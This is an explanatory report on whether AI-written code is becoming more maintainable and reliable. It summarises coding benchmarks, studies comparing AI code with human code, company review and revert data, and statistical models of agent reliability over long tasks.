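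One task shows how strict the blockers can be. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the agent must write a single function, LOG_WARNING, to print them all. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output, as the old code did. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer made it a blocker to leave any warning line outside LOG_WARNING, so the patch scores zero.

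A human reviewer would probably ask for a quick correction and merge the patch the same day. FrontierCode grades only the first version, so its scores, like METR's, show how often that version is good enough. Tests, scripts and a language model apply the criteria, instead of a maintainer reading each patch. To catch grading errors, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and also writes a valid solution of a different kind to make sure that it isn't rejected. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

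The score depends heavily on which tasks it includes. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (called Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The revised version also changed the rules, giving zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, part of the research group Epoch AI's guide to benchmarks. A trend line should therefore use scores from only one version.

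On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a Main score of 26.9% and Claude Fable 5, from around June, has 53.5%, according to third-party listings. Cognition reports 54.6% for the later Opus 5.5. If the listings are right, the best score doubled in about four months and then hardly changed. That plateau may be misleading, because Fable and Opus are different product lines. Within the Opus line, the score doubled between February and October.

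That rise is far steeper than any in METR's data. Part of it may come from better agent software, since each model runs in its own, and part from tuning to the benchmark. Cognition keeps the tasks private but lets developers run their models on them, so a developer can choose training methods that raise the score without seeing the tasks.

### What the harder version changed

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the tasks with harder ones from 55% more projects. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets requirements it should work out without being told. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Agents are weak at this, as their poor record on unmentioned defects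 shows.

Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
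| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

A chart joining the two versions would show the best score falling by 9 points, even though the model is the same. All eight models are recent, so their results show current performance on the new scale but not yet how fast scores are changing.

The spread between the models' scores is more informative. The eight models are 28 points apart on version 2.0. On version 1.1 they were all within 11 points of each other, and a forecaster could have concluded from those scores that the rest of the industry had nearly caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

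The extra blockers explain only part of this. As a rough approximation, suppose that the scores were pass rates and that a model cleared each blocker independently with the same probability. Then 43% more blockers would lower Opus 5.5's score from 54.6% to about 42%, and Kimi K3's from 44.2% to about 31%. Opus 5.5 did slightly better than that and Kimi K3 did far worse. Weaker models seem to have particular trouble with larger changes and unstated requirements, which version 1.1 tested less. So the steep rise on 1.1 probably overstates how much AI-written code has improved across all the models in use, even if it is about right for the best two.

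Neither version includes fresh attempts by human programmers, so FrontierCode can't show how close the models are to human acceptance rates. Some evidence suggests that people would lose marks too. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project actually merged, and Cognition says that its reviews often found subtle cases that those merged changes mishandled. In one merged change, an auditing agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Models could therefore match human contributors while scoring well below 100%.

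### Code that an agent keeps extending

METR and Cognition both judge a single change to code that people have maintained for years. Maintainability also depends on what happens after dozens of changes, when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no tests or record of its earlier reasoning.

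In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent will have to rewrite much of the first version if it builds Python into every part instead of keeping the language-specific parts separate.

Two measures track the state of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. To calculate it, Orlanski and colleagues first give each function a mass:

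mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so every "if" adds to it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function (complexity 20, 100 lines) and ten small ones (complexity 4, 25 lines each). The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400 = 0.50. If the agent adds a feature by putting the new code in the large function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/560 = 0.64. If it writes five more small functions instead, erosion falls to 200/500 = 0.40.

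The agents' code usually deteriorated during a run, with erosion rising in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The cost of each checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, and no agent solved any problem from start to finish. Prompts that asked for good code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly, and the agents passed slightly fewer checkpoints on average.

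Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects written by people. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it got worse faster. The comparison is loose because the human programmers weren't given the same 36 problems, and a small program that an agent builds in a few sittings differs from an established project in many ways besides who wrote it.

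Whether results rise or fall over successive models depends on the developer. In the table, "all tests" is the share of checkpoints at which the code passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, and "core tests" is the share at which it did what the description explicitly asked for.

| Model | All tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
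| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Anthropic's models got better at the core tests while their code became slightly more eroded and more verbose. OpenAI's models improved on both counts, and GPT-5.5's code is much better structured than GPT-5.2 Codex's. Structure and correctness can evidently improve together, but improvement in one doesn't guarantee it in the other.

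Newer models have made only modest progress. On data company Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed all tests at 28 of the 196 checkpoints. On a later version of the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed all tests at 32 and Opus 5.5 at 28, up from 19 for Opus 4.6. Astra's code had an erosion of 0.56 at a very high reasoning setting and 0.70 at a medium one, both worse than GPT-5.5's 0.49. The verbosity figures aren't comparable because Snorkel AI appears to have changed how it counts wasteful lines.

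The all-tests figure is strict by design. If an agent makes a mistake at the second of six checkpoints and never fixes it, it can pass at most one of the six. On the core tests, which are less strict, Opus 5.5 reached 74%, compared with 65% for Opus 4.6 on the earlier leaderboard. That 9-point gain is much smaller than the apparent doubling between the same two models on FrontierCode 1.1. Progress on single changes has so far carried over only partly to code that an agent has to keep extending.

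### Rewriting a whole system

The smallest test shows the fastest improvement. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) consists of one task, a complete rewrite of the code that lets several people edit a document at once in Proof, an online editor. The original code crashed repeatedly. Several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document, and their versions sometimes conflicted. A good rewrite chooses one authoritative copy, makes every other part rely on it, deletes the old code and shows that the faults behind earlier crashes have not returned.

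Rewrites by two senior engineers scored 89 and 96 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Fable 5 scored 91. Simplification, the category that best reflects maintainability, gives up to 25 points for ending up with a smaller system. Opus 4.7 scored 2, Opus 4.8 scored 15 and Fable 5 scored 24.

These scores are much less reliable than they look. For each model, Every published one selected run, not an average of several, and it gave each model different follow-up instructions. It told Fable 5 to check each of its design rules against the code and tests, which is close to what the scoring rewards. GPT-5.5 worked from a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. Two AI graders gave Opus 4.7's rewrite 29 and 38 points, so the choice of grader can change a score by 9 points. A jump from 33.5 to 91 is too large for the choice of grader to explain, but the instructions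 and luck could explain much of it.

If the result holds up on other systems, it might offer a remedy for the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues found. In their standard prompt, they tell the agent only to solve the next step, and the code decays as it does so. Every instead called the existing code "vibecoded slop" in its prompt and asked for a fresh design. A team could order such a clean-up whenever its code became hard to change, much as teams already set aside time to reduce technical debt. AI-written code might then stay maintainable even if agents never learn to keep it tidy as they go, provided that someone notices the decay and pays for the rewrite.

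## Comparisons with human code and records from live projects

The field criterion requires matched data showing that AI-written code causes no more defects or reverts than human code. Researchers published many studies of this kind in 2026. Some compare AI code with human code written for the same purpose, and others follow code changes through the history of real projects and companies. Most mix several generations of models, so they are better evidence of how good the code is than of how fast it is improving.

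### The same function, written twice

The largest comparison, by Improta and colleagues, pairs 787,562 human-written functions with versions that three models wrote from the same descriptions. It extends the group's 2025 conference paper, which covered only Python and Java, so the two aren't independent evidence.

The table shows the share of functions in which the security scanner found at least one weakness. The OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

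| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Qwen's figure for C is low partly because about 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, and the scanner can't find weaknesses in such code.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured per function or per line, because AI functions are about half as long as human ones. GPT-3.5's Python code has 1.6 times as many security findings per function as human code, but nearly three times as many per line. Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI versions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases, so neither measure gives a fully fair comparison.

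A single scanner rule can change how human and AI code compare on ordinary defects. The human Python code has 429,247 defects and GPT-3.5's has 185,110, but nearly half of the human total comes from one rule against using the internal parts of a class. Open-source programmers often break this rule on purpose, and without it the human total is about 227,000.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but two smaller tests in the study give some idea of change over time. In one, gpt-oss-20B worked from 2,000 of the descriptions that GPT-3.5 had used. It wrote fewer vulnerable functions than GPT-3.5 in both Python and Java, but its Python code drew more warnings about ordinary defects and its Java code drew about as many. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code for 600 especially difficult tasks, which Improta and colleagues had picked because earlier code for them was full of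 problems. The scanners found defects in about two-thirds of the results and security weaknesses in about a third. Because of how the tasks were picked, these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

Repeating the full comparison with each new generation of models would give a clean trend, because the functions and scanners would stay the same. But the trend would only cover raw output, before anyone had reviewed or corrected the code.

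### Code that people chose to keep

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied code that developers had added to their projects. They searched GitHub for comments crediting a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment described. They then looked for human code of similar size in the same part of the project, written before the project's first visible use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

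The scanner CodeQL raised fewer alerts on the AI code, at 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56 for human code. Much of the difference comes from harmless alerts about unused or ineffective code, which made up about half of the alerts in each group and were more common in human code. High-risk alerts were equally common in both, at about 0.5 per 1,000 lines.

The results by language are nearly the reverse of those for raw output. In this committed code, AI-written code had more high-risk alerts than human-written code in C, but fewer in Python and Java. Developers reject or repair many suggestions before committing them, which could explain part of the reversal. The two studies also used different scanners and models, so the contrast doesn't measure how much human editing helps.

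Mao and colleagues also found that AI and human code needed similar amounts of further work in the first week. Over 30 and 90 days, people changed the AI code more often, and it took longer to stabilize. A small number of heavily reworked commits (saved sets of changes) account for much of this difference. The human code also came from periods when the project's size was fairly stable, so some of the extra changes to AI code may reflect a busier project.

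The sample ends in December 2025 and is mostly ChatGPT code, with no breakdown by model generation. It also leaves out developers who used AI without saying so in a comment.

### Problems that stay in the code

A flaw matters less if it is soon fixed. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects that each carried a visible sign of one of five AI assistants. They scanned the code before and after each commit, attributed new problems on the changed lines to that commit, and checked whether those problems were still in the project's latest version.

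About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89% were code smells, which are signs of poor design such as unused variables or error handling that silently ignores every failure. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

Some of the problems were plain bugs. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin wrote a function that used a value called "cache" without defining it, so the function failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

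Overall, 22.7% of the problems were still present in the latest version. It is hard to say whether that is high without a human baseline, which Liu and colleagues left out because they couldn't be sure that unlabelled commits were free of AI code.

Their figures do show roughly how the rate of problems changed over time. The third column here is the number of problems divided by the number of commits.

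| Age of commit | Commits | Problems per commit | Problems still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 1.22 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 56,955 | 1.57 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 79,986 | 1.39 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 1.64 | 21.3% |

The newest commits, from around the start of 2026, introduced the most problems each, but this may not mean that the assistants' code got worse, because the figures don't adjust for the size of the commits or for which assistant wrote them. Claude's commits averaged 1.95 problems and GitHub Copilot's averaged 1.3. Suppose that these were the only two assistants and that Claude's share of commits rose from 20% to 60%. The average would rise from 1.43 to 1.69 even if neither assistant's code had changed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found similar variation among five coding agents. On several measures, quality and later upkeep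 differed more between agents than between agents and people.

The last column shows that problems more than nine months old were about as likely to still be present as those less than three months old, so most problems are probably either fixed within weeks or never fixed.

Studies of whole projects reach conflicting conclusions. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found little sign of a general decline in code quality in long-lived open-source projects after they adopted AI. Code smells became less dense, though better scanning tools or an unrelated clean-up could have caused that improvement. Security and complexity showed no clear change. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 projects in which complexity rose after developers adopted the coding tool Cursor, and stayed higher.

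Even the evidence on copied code conflicts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, cites a report by the analytics company GitClear that found the share of copy-pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. Mao and colleagues found about half as much duplication in AI code as in human code. GitClear counted changed lines regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them, so the increase could have causes other than AI.

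Differences in method explain some of these conflicts. Rahman and colleagues reran five published study designs on one set of 2,802 merged pull requests, and could change each result by altering one choice. One of the original studies had found that agents' code needs more corrective work than human code, but on the new data that result depended on how the analysis identified bug fixes among later commits. Rahman and colleagues' most stable finding, which favours AI, is that code from assistants that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tends to stay unmodified for longer than human code. This is weak evidence of quality, because people leave code alone when it works but also when nobody understands it well enough to change it.

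### A company that doubled its output

Company records can be more complete than public ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

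AI may not account for all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from other changes at the company.

Reverts didn't surge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, and developers didn't open unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. Yet people were checking the code much less:

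| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A steady revert share is reassuring under those conditions, but it covers only one kind of harm. Teams revert a change when it visibly breaks something soon after release, but they are unlikely to revert one that contains an undiscovered security hole or makes later work harder. He and colleagues also counted reverts without tracing each one back to the change it undid, so their figures don't show whether AI or human changes failed more often. Reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, an increase that the identity for released defects would predict.

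Raw counts of problems per change can mislead when the changes differ in size. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in 2025 that its tool found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI changes as in human ones. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests changed about 56% more lines than other pull requests by the same developers. If issues increase in proportion to lines changed, that difference alone would give AI changes about 1.6 times as many issues, even if the code were equally good.

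### How better models can leave defect rates flat

Models improved a great deal during the 28 months that He and colleagues studied. One possible reason reverts didn't fall further is that people gave the better models harder work. The invented figures below show how this could hide a large improvement.

| Type of task | Defects per 100 changes, old model | Defects per 100 changes, new model | Share of work, old model | Share of work, new model |
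|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 2.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 5% | 20% |

The new model makes half as many mistakes on every type of task. But the overall rate falls only from 9.5 to 9.25 defects per 100 changes, because hard tasks now make up more of the work. If reviewers also catch only 70% of defects instead of 80%, the number that reach users rises from 1.9 to 2.8 per 100 changes.

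Some evidence suggests that both shifts are under way. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall. This fits a move towards more demanding work, although longer changes could also reflect wordier code.

Review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detectable use of AI, so most of the decline isn't specific to code known to involve AI. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer faults or that automated reviewers had already pointed them out.

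Defect rates would also stay flat if models had stopped improving. In tests that give successive models the same tasks, newer models write secure and mergeable code more often, so improvement has not stopped completely. But those gains might not carry over to the everyday work that developers give to AI. Checking that requires comparing older and newer models in the same live setting.

### Older and newer models in the same hands

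A US export control directive accidentally created such a comparison when it cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 GitHub users who had tried the model in those three days. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, and some returned to Fable 5 when access resumed.

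Hua used difference-in-differences, with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5 as the control group. If the merge rate of Fable 5 users fell by 3 points during the suspension while the control group's fell by 2 for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a 1-point drop.

Hua also studied 1,208 developers in the weeks before and after they switched to a newer Claude model, across five upgrades. The results are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

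| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Switch to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Reverted within 30 days | 0.0 (−0.4 to +0.4) | Too few to estimate |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.0) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The better models didn't noticeably increase the number of pull requests that developers merged each week either.

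However, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied. Before the upgrades, developers who later switched already merged about 95% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 5 points.

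Failed checks are more informative because tests don't depend on the author's opinion. If newer models had cut the failure rate by much more than 1.4 points, Hua would probably have detected it. But an agent can run the tests and fix its mistakes before it opens a pull request, so these checks miss many of the errors on which models differ.

The revert data contain one hint of improvement. Around the upgrades, Hua counted 16 reverted changes from before the switch and only 2 from after it. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, since one developer undoing a batch of changes could account for most of the difference.

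Hua also checked whether developers gave the newer models harder tasks. The length of the descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features all stayed about the same. This counts against an immediate shift towards harder work. But the comparison covers only one week on either side of the upgrade, and people may need months to learn what they can trust a new model to do. The changes at He and colleagues' company built up over most of a year.

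Hua offers another explanation, that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. If so, a better model can improve little on routine work, and the gains will show up first on tasks hard enough for the older model to fail. The public records in this study are poorly suited to detecting those gains. They cover only pull requests that name the model, about 1% of those that developers merged with Claude Code, and most were in the authors' own projects.

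### What would settle the question

Choosing the tasks in advance is one way to separate the effect of harder work from real stagnation. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose doing this with old problems from mature open-source projects. They plan to restore each project to its state just before a programmer fixed a reported problem, then ask an agent to fix it from the same report. They will compare the technical debt in the two versions and how fast it builds up over successive releases.

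They have published the design but no results. They will use only fixes from before 2021, so that AI couldn't have written the human versions, but the models may have been trained on many of those fixes. The three models they chose, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, belong to roughly the same generation, so the study would give a human baseline but would show a trend only if somebody repeated it with later models.

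To compare models on live work, a company could have someone rate the difficulty of each request, then assign it at random to last year's model or this year's. Reviewers wouldn't know which model had written the code, and the company would trace each defect found over the following year to the change that caused it. If models had stagnated, both would have similar defect rates at each level of difficulty. If models had improved but were being given harder work, the newer one would have a lower defect rate at each level, even if the company's overall rate stayed flat.

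Such a trial would also need to count all confirmed defects, not only reverts, which would reduce the number of changes it needs. At a revert rate of 0.5%, for example, each model would need to write almost 10,000 changes for the company to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Few teams produce that many comparable changes before the next model arrives, although a large company could.

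## Arguments and measurements on whether reliability rises with capability

Until somebody runs such a trial, a forecaster needs other evidence on whether better models also make fewer mistakes in work they can already do. The answer to this question about reliability may differ from the answer to whether models will manage harder tasks. Sceptics and optimists start from the same arithmetic.

### Small errors over many steps

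If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it gets through 69 steps without an error only about half the time (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). Sceptics conclude that agents that look nearly perfect on short tasks will keep failing at long ones.

But the same formula makes small improvements very valuable. The table shows how many steps an agent can complete at three success rates.

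| Step error rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 11 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Halving the step error rate doubles the length of task an agent can handle. A fall from 1% to 0.1% would raise the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.9%, but it would make workable tasks ten times as long. The last column supports the sceptics' view, though, because an agent that completes 693 steps half the time can manage only 10 if it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

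METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which it predicts a given success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of the step formula for these data. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human expert would need for the task, so

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

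where t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes.

Ord's simple model fitted METR's data fairly well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model implies about three times. But the 80% and 50% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days respectively, so on these tasks reliability at the 80% level kept up with capability.

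Nobody yet knows whether the same is true at 99% reliability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, but that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

### Mistakes that an agent can see

The step formula treats every error as fatal, but agents run tests, read error messages and try again. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error unrepaired. Not counting the extra steps for repairs, this raises the workable length from 69 steps to 693, as much as a tenfold fall in errors would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs by GPT-4 with those of a later model and found that agents had become much better at adapting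 to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

In the same comparison, agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback. Crashes and failed tests give an agent that feedback, but security holes and tangled functions usually produce no error message. Self-correction should therefore improve functional correctness sooner than security or maintainability.

Individual steps can also become harder in a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 small calculations. The first 24 were the same in both. In one experiment, the model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains twice as long, success on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points.

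Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the extra work. These are small models doing simple arithmetic, but a coding agent also works from a growing record of its actions. Its error rate per step may therefore rise during a task, unless better models handle long inputs better.

### Bad luck or the wrong kind of task

In February 2026, Ord changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

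success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's original model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

As models improved, k hardly changed. The gains came from a larger λ, which stretches the whole curve. If that continues, each doubling of the 50% horizon will also double the 80% and 99% horizons, so reliability will rise with capability.

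But reliability and capability don't rise at the same speed on a fixed task. For a task well within an agent's range, the failure rate is roughly (t/λ)^k. Doubling λ halves that rate if k is 1, but cuts it by only about a third if k is 0.6. To go from 10% failures to 1%, λ, and with it the horizon, would have to double 3.3 times if k is 1 and 5.5 times if k is 0.6.

The lower value of k also implies worse results on short tasks. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, it gives a 99% horizon of about six seconds. That figure extrapolates far beyond the data, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Another curve fits slightly better and, according to Ord, puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

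The average failure rate per step can fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work on a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. On the first step, the average risk is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the riskier tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is only about 2.2%. Zhao proves that a time-horizon curve can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a real decline within each task.

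Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. METR looked at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have agreed about 3% of the time.

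Other models besides GPT-5 show the same pattern. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of the model and task pairs in METR's data. The figure would have been about 60% if the odds of success had depended only on how long a task takes a human. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older example from customer service, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of the tasks on a single try and 25% on all eight tries. If every task had had the same odds and the tries had been independent, it would have completed about 2% on all eight.

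So a 50% success rate mostly reflects a mix of tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't. This weakens the compounding argument, because much of what looks like accumulated bad luck is a lack of capability that newer models may fix. But it also means that running the agent again often won't help.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They defined twelve metrics, borrowing ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

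| Group | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar resources |
| Robustness (3) | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a score that combines the two |
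| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is when it does |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covered 14 models in its February preprint and 15 in the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA (web research and work with files) and τ-bench (customer service). They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily across 18 months of model releases, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

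The group's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, adds results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All are clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results yet for newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Neither benchmark is about writing software, so these results are only indirect evidence about code. They also look less discouraging when one compares agents by accuracy. All six agents with an accuracy above 65% have an overall reliability of at least 0.84, and none of the other nine scores above 0.80. These four agents show the range:

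| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Outcome consistency dips in the middle because of how the researchers define it. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent has been perfectly consistent. An agent that fails at almost everything can therefore get a high score, and its score will usually fall as it starts to succeed at some tasks some of the time.

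The preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The figures above come from the corrected version.

As accuracy approaches 100%, consistency has to rise too, because the results of an agent that almost always succeeds can't vary much. When average accuracy A is above 50%, average consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A flat consistency score while accuracy climbs from 17% to 80% is therefore a poor guide to what will happen between 80% and 99%.

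In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether high accuracy could make reliability irrelevant. They think that would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% in high-stakes autonomous work, and they doubt that current kinds of agent are on course to reach it. They reject a straight-line forecast from their own results, which would give perfect reliability in three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

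That is a more sensible assumption than a straight line, and it doesn't imply that progress will stop. If failures halved every year, each tenfold reduction would take about 3.3 years. An agent that failed 10% of the time at the end of 2026 would fail 2.5% of the time at the end of 2028 and about 0.6% at the end of 2030. A 0.6% failure rate could be low enough for an internal report, but not for a medical device.

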